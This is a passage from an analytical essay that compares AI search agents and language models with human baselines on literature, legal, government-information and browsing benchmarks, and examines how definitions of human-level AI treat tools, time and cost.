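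The researchers tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions that each require finding one particular paper and reading past its abstract. Question writers chose papers from the previous three years and asked about obscure findings in the main text that didn't appear in the title or abstract and, ideally, appeared nowhere else in the scientific literature. Wrong options were plausible in context, such as other genes that the same paper discussed. Writers often checked on Google Scholar that the answer wasn't trivial to find, and the team dropped questions that a person or an existing AI system could answer from a different source.

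The nine people in the human baseline had, or were working towards, doctorates in biology or a related science. They received 20 to 40 questions at a time and had up to a week to answer them, using any online tools and their institutions' journal access. They earned between $3 and $12 per question, depending partly on how many they got right. Both the people and the models could decline a question by choosing "insufficient information". The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

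| | PaperQA2 | Nine people |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Share of questions attempted | about 78% | about 92% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 12 | about 24 |

Skarlinski and colleagues call the agent's precision superhuman and report no significant difference in accuracy between the agent and people. Both statements are correct because the agent and the people got about the same number of questions right, but the people gave twice as many wrong answers. This was because they attempted the kind of questions the agent declined.

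Which result matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer loses *p* points, the agent scores 66.0 − 12*p* per hundred questions and the people score 67.7 − 24*p*, so the agent scores higher when *p* exceeds about 0.14. Someone who plans to check every answer could treat the two as equal, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them should probably prefer the agent.

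The people also had more reason to guess than PaperQA2 did. They earned a bonus for each right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so an unsure person did better by guessing. PaperQA2 had instructions to say it couldn't answer if its passages were insufficient. Part of the gap in precision therefore comes from this difference, and paying people for precision might have narrowed it.

"Superhuman" here means better than the average of nine people. Their precision had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points, so the best one or two may well have matched the agent. With so few people, the accuracy data are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 11 points to an agent lead of about 7.

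People in the baseline may also have had AI help, since the researchers asked them not to use tools such as ChatGPT but could not enforce this. The researchers did most of the engineering on the agent with 147 questions, then wrote another 101 to check that they had not tuned it to the first set. Its accuracy on the new questions was not significantly different.

Skarlinski and colleagues report that the agent matches or exceeds experts on three tasks, but their evidence is weaker for one of them, spotting claims that other papers contradict. When experts read the same passages as the agent, they agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims and with the agent on only 60.4%. The researchers suspect the agent was overconfident.

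### Longer answers with sources

Looking up one finding is a small part of research, which usually ends in a written answer. The same team used PaperQA2 to build WikiCrow, a program that writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. Experts graded 375 statements from 240 WikiCrow articles and the Wikipedia articles on the same genes, without knowing which source each came from.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
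|---|---|---|
| Cited source supports the statement | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited source doesn't support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Volunteers write the Wikipedia articles, working for as long as they like, and may leave them unfinished. The researchers excluded very short articles, which removed the worst examples, but the rest still don't represent a specialist's best effort. The result is useful to a reader choosing between the existing WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles. It doesn't show that WikiCrow would write a better article than a geneticist given a week, a search engine and the fee that the LitQA2 participants received.

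An unsupported statement can still be true. The researchers judged that 16 of the 42 unsupported statements from Wikipedia were probably true but had a missing or overly broad citation.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that searches with specialists, using questions that call for a short literature review. The system retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations. Sixteen experts with PhD-level knowledge compared its answers with ones that other experts had written (UW-Madison Data Science, *OpenScholar*). They preferred the system's answers to the experts' 70% of the time when it was built on GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model.

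Length may explain some of this preference. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two versions' answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while the experts' averaged 424. According to the study, the system's advantage came mainly from greater breadth and depth, which are easier to achieve with more words. A word limit for both sides would show how much of the preference remains.

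Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's own summaries to the experts' only 31% of the time, largely because ChatGPT's left too much out. Retrieval therefore seems to have made a large difference. *Nature* published the study in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), but the systems it tested date from 2024. The researchers don't think such systems can fully automate literature reviews, according to Nature Asia (2026).

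Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) ran a similar test, comparing lawyers with ChatGPT, which searches the web by default, and three products designed for legal research. It used 200 legal research questions typical of private practice in the United States. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Another firm supplied the lawyers, who were experienced in legal research, had two weeks, and could use any tool that didn't involve generative AI.

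Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without being told who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The lawyers who answered the questions scored 69%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, with ChatGPT the lowest.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question and received fewer zeros. Vals AI suggests that they wrote shorter, more direct answers and lost marks for omitting points that the model answers included. A client might not mind some of those omissions.

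Some of the report's figures make the AI products' lead look larger than it was. The products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. These margins imply an overall lead of about 21 points for AI, but its lead in total scores was only 5 to 9 points. The margins may come from comparing the lawyers with the best product on each question, which a customer couldn't identify in advance.

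Companies could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies didn't take part and that at least one major vendor kept its results private, so the range of 74% to 78% may leave out weaker products. The lawyers could not withdraw, but they all came through one firm and may not be typical of the profession.

### Finding the right government page

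People did much better on questions about public services. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 576 official web pages from the United States, Canada and Australia for *CIVI* and had a language model write questions about matters such as fees, deadlines and eligibility. Two specialists checked every question against its page. Each of the 4,097 questions has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a test-taker must select every correct option and no others.

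Five people answered the same 150 questions with unlimited time and unrestricted use of search engines, and averaged 92.67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten search agents, scored 77.33% on those questions, 15 points lower. The standard error of its score is about 3.4 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The people's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.1 points, so even the lowest must have been above 86%, higher than the best agent's score.

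The human participants were unpaid volunteers whom the researchers knew personally, and Liu and colleagues call them an "attentive" baseline. A hurried person looking up a parking rule would probably do worse. The volunteers had unrestricted search access, so their search pages may also have shown AI-written answers.

Searching raised the models' average accuracy by 10.0 points over closed-book answering. Almost all of this gain depended on letting the models write their own queries and search more than once. When the researchers searched once with the question's exact words and gave the models the top three results, the gain was less than one point.

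To find out why the agents failed, the researchers gave each model the correct page for every question it had got wrong and asked again with search switched off. The models corrected more than 95% of their errors. The researchers then checked what the models had originally done on the questions they corrected. On average, 34.5% of all failures came from not searching at all, and another 37.6% from searching without ever retrieving the right page.

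Misreading was a much rarer problem. According to one Australian page, a secondary-school child who needs supervision may qualify for a childcare subsidy if the child is 13 or under, or is 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 quoted this rule correctly but still chose "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" as one of its answers.

The agents could make at most three rounds of queries and retrieve ten pages, limits that the people didn't face. These limits may have caused some of the retrieval failures, but they can't explain the failures in which an agent didn't search. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 13.5% of questions. It was also worse at choosing when to search than the other models the researchers could assess. Its accuracy on the questions it answered without searching was lower than its closed-book accuracy on the whole test.

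Making an agent search every time isn't enough to ensure a high score. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 searched for nearly every question and had the two lowest scores, at 45% and 51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for 62% of questions and had the highest score.

All ten agents also used the same outside search service, Exa, which may have put Gemini at a disadvantage. On *HyperBrowseComp*, the multilingual browsing test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25.5% of the questions with Google's built-in search and 18.2% with Exa. Its score on government questions might therefore have been higher with the search tool its users normally get, but it is unclear whether that would have closed a 15-point gap.

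People also did much better than models on a test that resembles searching for a half-remembered article. *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) took three statements from an article, replaced the names with words such as "someone", and asked for a page that mentioned all three. Experts with 15 minutes per question found a correct page for about 81% of 84 sampled questions. Six search systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all scored below 35% on the full set.

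The experts scored 86% on an article's main points and 79% on its minor details, while GPT-4o scored 59% and 12%. Part of the problem was technical, since the three open-source agents often failed to load pages that a person could open in a browser. These models are much older than those in *CIVI*, so the gap has probably narrowed.

### Puzzles that take an hour

People lose most of this advantage on harder searches. *HyperBrowseComp* covers 13 languages, and 64% of its questions depend on something other than ordinary text, such as a video, map or scanned book. One German question begins with a video of someone driving through a city in a truck simulator. The searcher has to identify the real street, notice a bank there and look up a figure in that bank's 2010 pay report.

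Native speakers tried 30 of the questions, ten each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. They could browse freely but not use a language model, and they could give up after an hour. They solved 15, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model on the full test, solved 13 of the same 30.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 8 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 10 |

The people's two-question lead comes from the 12 questions that only one side solved, which split seven to five in their favor. If each of these had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three-quarters of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the people's lead runs from about −16 to +29 percentage points. The sample is too small to show either that one side is better or that the two are equal.

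A person and the model both succeeded on eight of the 30 questions, only slightly more than the six or seven expected if their results were unrelated. So a question that was hard for a person was not reliably hard for the model. In Indonesian, for example, people solved six and the model three, while in Vietnamese the model solved seven and people six. Together, they solved 20 questions, but a person working with the model could reach that total only by recognising which answer was right whenever they disagreed.

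On the sampled questions, people scored 50% and the model scored 43%. The model's score was higher there than its 32% on the whole test, partly because a third of the sampled questions were in Vietnamese, its strongest language. Comparing the people's 50% with the model's whole-test score would therefore inflate their lead from 7 points to 18.

The choice of questions also put the model at a disadvantage. The researchers started with 500 questions and removed 77 that closed-book models had answered. Gemini 3.7 Flash was one of the seven models they used to filter the questions. This filter makes sense in a test of searching, but it removes questions on which stored knowledge would have helped. If the model had answered all 77 correctly, its overall score would have been 42% instead of 32%. People might also have found those questions easier, but nobody tested people on them.

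The choice of search tool changed the models' ranking. With each company's own search tool, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 31.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.2%. With Exa, Gemini fell to 22.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 26.7%, which put it in first place. A score for a model with search is therefore incomplete without the name of the search tool.

People also spent longer on each question. They averaged 90 minutes, including questions they gave up on, while Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged about 18 minutes across the full test. If they had stopped after 18 minutes, people would probably have solved far fewer questions. But the model stopped when it was ready to answer, and it might have solved more with further attempts.

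Models have done better than people on some other tests of this kind, including *LiveBrowseComp* and *EvoBrowseComp*. Checking one candidate after another helps solve the puzzles in these tests, but it bores and tires people. The puzzles are also obviously obscure, which gives a model good reason to search. A question about a council fee looks ordinary, so a model may answer it from memory when it should have searched. This could help explain why models do better than people on hard puzzles but much worse on simple questions about official information, although the tests used different models and search tools.

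### How people and models search

Researchers can compare the searches themselves when each step is recorded. In *GISA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 15 graduate students specialising in information retrieval answer 373 questions while a browser extension logged their queries and the pages they opened. The students could use only Google and were told to ignore its AI-generated summaries. Many questions asked for a table, such as one listing South Korea's presidents and whether each had declared martial law.

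| Average per question | People | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Pages opened | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| Pages opened per query | 5.4 | 0.6 |

People made fewer queries than the model and read more. Their successive queries also shared more words, which suggests that they were refining one line of inquiry, while the model was more likely to try something new.

The model's errors are consistent with reading too little. Zhu and colleagues classified the errors in 50 questions that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had got wrong. About half concerned the search itself. In 17.5% of errors, the model didn't follow a useful link on a page it had opened, and in another 17.5% it found conflicting information and didn't check further. Badly chosen queries accounted for 14.3%, and misunderstanding the question for only 3.2%. The largest category, at 31.7%, was failing to follow instructions about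 the form of the answer.

Claude's average score was 0.76 out of 1 on questions where its searches strongly resembled a person's and 0.56 where the resemblance was weak. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that training models to search more like people could help. However, easier questions may also be the ones that lead people and models to the same few pages, which would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to make a model open more pages and see whether its score rises.

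A cap of 30 tool uses per question may also have discouraged reading. The people averaged 22 to 23 queries and page visits combined, so a person who needed an unusually long search would have exceeded the cap. The researchers say the cap was enough for most tasks but left a few without enough information.

*GISA* doesn't show whether people or models are more accurate. The students' answers, after other people had checked them, became the answer key, so the students have no separate score. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched the key exactly on 19.3% of answers. Exact matching is a harsh measure for tables, which have about 46 entries on average. A searcher who got each entry right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get a table of that size perfect only a quarter of the time. Claude got about 65% on the measure that gives credit for individual entries. A second group of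 people working from scratch would probably also fall well short of 100% on exact matches.

### When searching makes a model less accurate

Searching can lead both people and models to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They then repeated some of the questions with web search, allowing up to five searches for each, and compared both estimates with the true figure.

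Claude Sonnet's typical error grew by 140% with search, and Gemini Pro's by 77%. Gemini Flash's didn't change significantly. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but it gave comparable answers to only 32 questions, and the improvement could easily be due to chance. Across the four models, the estimate made with search was better only about 40% of the time.

Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and helps those that don't. This is plausible because more accurate estimates have more room to get worse, but their figures fit the explanation poorly. Without search, Claude Sonnet's typical error on the full set of questions was about 80% of the true value, worse than GPT-5.2's 71%. Only Gemini Pro was both accurate to begin with and clearly worse after searching.

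The questions may be a better explanation. The researchers calculated the true figures from raw survey data and chose statistics that don't appear directly in published sources. A search could therefore return only similar numbers, perhaps for another country, year or definition, and a model might rely too heavily on one of them. Search did the most harm on American health statistics for particular groups, but made little difference on job-market figures and national health statistics. The experiment was preliminary, with 25 questions from each of four data sets and every model on its lowest reasoning setting.

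It also had no human group, so it can't show whether people would have resisted the misleading figures better. Aslett and colleagues' participants were often misled when they looked up false news stories. A test that gave people and models the same search results, including some near misses, would directly compare how well they judge sources, without the differences in search tools and limits that affect the other comparisons.

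## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

Five volunteers with search engines beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could also search, on questions about government services. If the volunteers had answered from memory, Gemini would almost certainly have won, since few people remember what a permit costs in another country. Definitions of human-level and superhuman AI rarely specify whether the humans can use search.

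### What the definitions specify about tools

In a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had used the same definition with an earlier group of researchers. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large expert survey.

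"Unaided" here probably means without help from people, not without a search engine. Several of the survey's more specific tasks require a machine to work "without more input from humans", and two require it to find answers on the internet. The definition doesn't specify which tools the human workers may use. Workers normally have the tools of their trade, so the natural reading is that they can use search, but respondents had to decide that for themselves.

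The two internet tasks are clearer. A machine must answer "easily Googleable" questions better than an expert on the topic who also has internet access. One task covers short facts, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, and the other covers open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave starts. An expert who can look up the answer will seldom get it wrong, which leaves a machine little room to do better. On the lizard question, a machine might improve on the expert's answer by explaining that the count depends on whether introduced species are included.

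Small changes in wording may greatly affect the results of such surveys. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform workers at every task by 2047, and the same chance that they could do so at every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. Specifying whether the workers may search might also shift the dates, but the researchers didn't test this.

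In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed rating AI systems by how many skilled adults they match or beat. "Competent" means the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The researchers call it an "open question" whether the people may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. They set no rule for the machine's tools, but they want to judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, so a system that searches would presumably qualify.

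A model's level can depend on what tools the people it is compared with are allowed to use. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists who had internet access, which would make it "Expert" on that test. Against virologists working from memory, it might have reached "Exceptional".

The top level is almost impossible to prove by sampling people. Even if a model beats all 60 experts in a random sample, as many as 5% of all experts could still be better. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but they used the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

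Burnell and colleagues also say that people in a baseline should have the same tools as the AI system, and that when a system searches for historical events, the test no longer measures its memory of them. Their human group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. If a model beat those adults at law or virology, the result would reveal little about how it compares with a lawyer or a virologist.

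*A Definition of AGI* compares a model with one well-educated adult and calls reliance on external search a "capability contortion", meaning that one ability covers for a weakness in another. It argues that search makes up for unreliable recall and hides the lack of a memory that stores new experiences. It therefore bans external tools in its tests of commonsense, hallucination (inventing facts) and long-term storage. A model passes the hallucination test if its hallucination rate on SimpleQA is below 5%. The paper allows search for current affairs, presumably because a model's training text ends at some date.

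The paper gives no general rule about what the adult may use. But many of its tests come from psychology or American school exams, which people normally take without references, so the implied adult is mostly unaided.

Forecasting questions can state the baseline more explicitly. Anthony (2016) posted *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters have given a 96% chance of yes. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* uses the same terms. In both, three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, face a machine in a two-hour exam designed to favour the students, and both sides have full access to the internet. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines human-level machine intelligence as AI better than humans at every cognitive task,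 and mentions neither tools nor cost.

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* describes the most demanding baseline, which is human experts with search engines, spreadsheets and other language models. Under the proposal it describes, an AI would be called superintelligent if it could write questions that these experts can't answer, but whose answers are easy to verify once revealed. A commenter objected that very hard problems with known answers are easy to construct. For example, an ordinary program can scramble a password so thoroughly that no expert can recover it, and nobody would call that program superintelligent. Another commenter suggested requiring that a different AI be able to solve the problems.

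| Definition | Human side | May the human search? | May the machine search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Human workers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Grace and colleagues, easily searchable questions | An expert on the topic | Yes | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults; all humans at the top level | Left open | Not specified |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | If the machine may | Depends on the test |
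| *A Definition of AGI* | One well-educated adult | Not specified, mostly implied no | For current affairs, but not for several memory tests |
| Anthony | Three graduate students | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Humans | Not specified | Not specified |
| Canary Institute | Experts | Yes, and may use other models | Not specified |

### A rule for a complete verdict

Since the definitions differ so much, anyone who calls a model better than people needs to specify which people were tested and give the score, tools, time and cost for each side.

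Without search, o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. This comparison is much more informative than "o3 is superhuman at virology", but it is still incomplete because SecureBio's account of the test gives no time limit.

The rule should include cost because a model can be as accurate as people and still be a poor substitute for them. The biologists who answered LitQA2's questions about research papers earned between $3 and $12 per question. A search agent that matched their accuracy at $15 per question would fail the surveys' requirement that machines work more cheaply than people.

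Under the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, developers should report the average time people spent as well as the time they were allowed. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one wasn't suitable or feasible, for instance by estimating what it would have cost. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

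### Four results under two baselines

The table gives four earlier results under both human baselines. "No study" means that nobody has measured people on that test under that condition.

| Test and model | Model's score | People from memory | People with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases, AMIE | 59.1% | 36.1%: model ahead | 44.4%: model ahead |
| Interactive diagnosis, Microsoft's system with o3 | 85.5% | 19.9%: model ahead | No study |
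| Virology Capabilities Test, o3 | 43.8% | No study | 22.1%: model ahead |
| Government services, Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 77.3% | No study | 92.7%: people ahead |

Only the AMIE study tested people both with and without search, and search narrowed the model's lead without reversing it. The other three comparisons each used only one of these baselines. Adding the other would probably change the winner only for government services, since few people remember such details without search. To change the other two results, virologists would have to double their score without the internet, which is unlikely, and doctors would have to more than quadruple their score in the interactive exercises with search.

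Assuming that search helps people at all, it can change the winner only when

people from memory < model < people with search

The range between the scores of people without search and people with it runs from 36.1% to 44.4% on the AMIE cases. A series of models that improved by ten points a year would cross it in ten months. The range is 72% to 86% on the second-year exam at Imperial College London, and it is probably much wider on questions about government fees. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for facts that people rarely remember but can easily look up. A model that outscores people who search has usually also outscored people who don't.

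Burnell and colleagues' equal-tools rule would exclude the virology comparison, because the experts had the internet and o3 didn't. The rule seems too strict when the side with fewer tools wins. Unequal tools are a much bigger problem when they favour the winner, as they would if Gemini searched for a parking fee and a volunteer had to guess it.

### Three opponents for a broad claim

Each result in the table concerns one subject, but the claim that a model knows more than any person covers all subjects. That claim could mean that the model beats a specialist with search access on questions in her own field, one generalist with search access on questions across all fields, or a panel of specialists who each answer questions in their own field.

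The invented forty-field test from earlier shows how different these baselines are. The model scores 60% in every field. Suppose search raises a specialist's score to 95% in her own field and 50% in each of the others.

| Opponent with search | Opponent's score | Model's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist, own field only | 95% | 60% | Specialist |
| The same person, all forty fields | 51% | 60% | Model |
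| Forty specialists, one per field | 95% | 60% | Panel |

Beating one specialist is much easier than beating a panel. If the model's chemistry score rose to 97%, it would beat the chemist, but its overall score would barely reach 61%.

Existing studies have mostly tested specialists in their own fields, most clearly the virologists but also the lawyers in Vals AI's legal research test. On average, the models scored higher than both groups.

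Evidence about generalists is more scattered. The annotator who checked 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the people who attempted BrowseComp's puzzles all searched for facts on many subjects. The annotator did far better than a model working from memory, while the puzzle solvers did worse than the best search agents. But both tests cover short, isolated facts. Nobody has had the same person use search to answer advanced questions in dozens of fields and compared the results with a model's.

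No study has tested a full panel of specialists, with one for each field. GPQA's expert validators come closest, since each answered questions in their own field, but they covered only biology, physics and chemistry. None of FrontierMath's teams had a specialist in every field. *Humanity's Last Exam* covers many more subjects but has no score from a full panel.

A broad claim is harder to prove even with enough specialists. Suppose a model is better than the specialist in all forty fields, and each field's test has a 90% chance of showing this. The chance that all forty tests show it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Comparing average scores across all the fields would avoid this problem, but a high average can hide fields where the model is much worse than the specialist.

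The list of fields affects an average too. If a tester divides medicine into ten specialties and leaves law as one field, medicine counts ten times as much as law. This division favors a model that is strong in medicine.

### How a time limit changes the result

A generalist with search also needs a lot of time. At 30 minutes a question, one person would need 224 hours, or 28 eight-hour days, to attempt GPQA's 448 questions.

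Suppose this person and a model would each get 60% right if they could finish the test, and the model takes one minute per question. If both have only one eight-hour day, the person attempts 16 questions and gets about 10 right, which is 2% of the test. The model finishes with half an hour to spare and gets about 269 right. The time limit has changed a tie into a score of 60% to 2% in the model's favor, although both got the same share of their attempted questions right.

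The person could instead spread the day over all 448 questions, with 64 seconds for each. She would barely have time to type a query and open a page, so her score would fall towards what she could get from memory. A tight time limit can therefore make a search-aided baseline close to an unaided one, even though researchers would still describe participants in the published work as having full access to the web.

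Hiring more people would restore the tie, since twenty-eight equally good searchers could finish the test in one day. At about $33 an hour, the minimum rate in the FrontierMath competition, they would cost roughly $7,400. The limit was really on person-hours, so a verdict needs to include cost as well as time.

Whether speed should count depends on the claim being tested. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure response speed but don't include it among the cognitive faculties they list, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Moving a model to faster chips would make it answer sooner without adding to its knowledge. Similarly, a slow typist can know as much as a fast one.

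*A Definition of AGI* also gives speed its own score, separate from general knowledge, but some of its memory tests are timed. In one, the model has a minute to list as many uses for a pencil as it can, and it has to do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. Timing such tests makes some sense, because we usually say that someone knows a fact if she can give it promptly, and that she can find it out if she needs half an hour online.

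For a claim about knowledge, time matters mainly because it separates remembering from looking up. Beyond that, a faster answer is more useful but is not evidence of more knowledge. Grace and colleagues included speed in at least one of their tasks, which requires a machine to fold laundry "as well and as fast" as a typical clothing-shop employee. For their tasks about easily searchable questions, they specified only better answers, so a machine that gave the same answers as the expert in a hundredth of the time would arguably not qualify.

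### Who claims breadth, and against whom

Researchers who disagree about whether models have surpassed people in breadth are often comparing models with different people. Epoch AI thought models were very likely already ahead on the full FrontierMath test, compared with one person or a small team who had to cover every area of mathematics. A panel with a specialist for each area might do much better. Microsoft's researchers discussed "superhuman performance" in diagnosis relative to a single generalist doctor working from memory.

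Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a related argument in 2023. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, leading models were already artificial general intelligence because they could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many tasks and work in several languages. The summary includes no comparison with a human group and no mention of tools. Morris and colleagues replied that this range isn't enough if the answers aren't reliably correct. They placed the models of September 2023 at their lowest AI level for factual tasks, about equal to an unskilled person or slightly better. Their higher levels compare models with skilled adults, but they didn't specify what tools those adults could use.

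Canary Institute measures how rare a person has to be to match a model, but only in mathematics. Two AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which about one American in eight million achieves, and Canary Institute converts that rarity into a "Math-IQ" of at least 177. Olympiad contestants work without references, so this baseline is unaided. The same article describes a proposal that uses experts with language models as the baseline, which is far harder for a model to beat. The method also exaggerates rarity because each country can send only six students a year, so an equally able seventh student counts as someone who couldn't match the model.

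*A Definition of AGI* reaches the opposite conclusion about breadth, describing the AI systems of 2025 as "narrower than well-educated humans overall", but it measures breadth across ten kinds of ability, including vision, hearing and long-term memory. On general knowledge alone, it gives GPT-5 nine points out of ten.

Even a perfect ten would not show that a model knows more than everyone. Full marks in science require proficiency in only two of physics, chemistry and biology. Social science requires two of five subjects, and history two of four. A model that had mastered every subject would score the same as one that was barely proficient in two subjects from each group.
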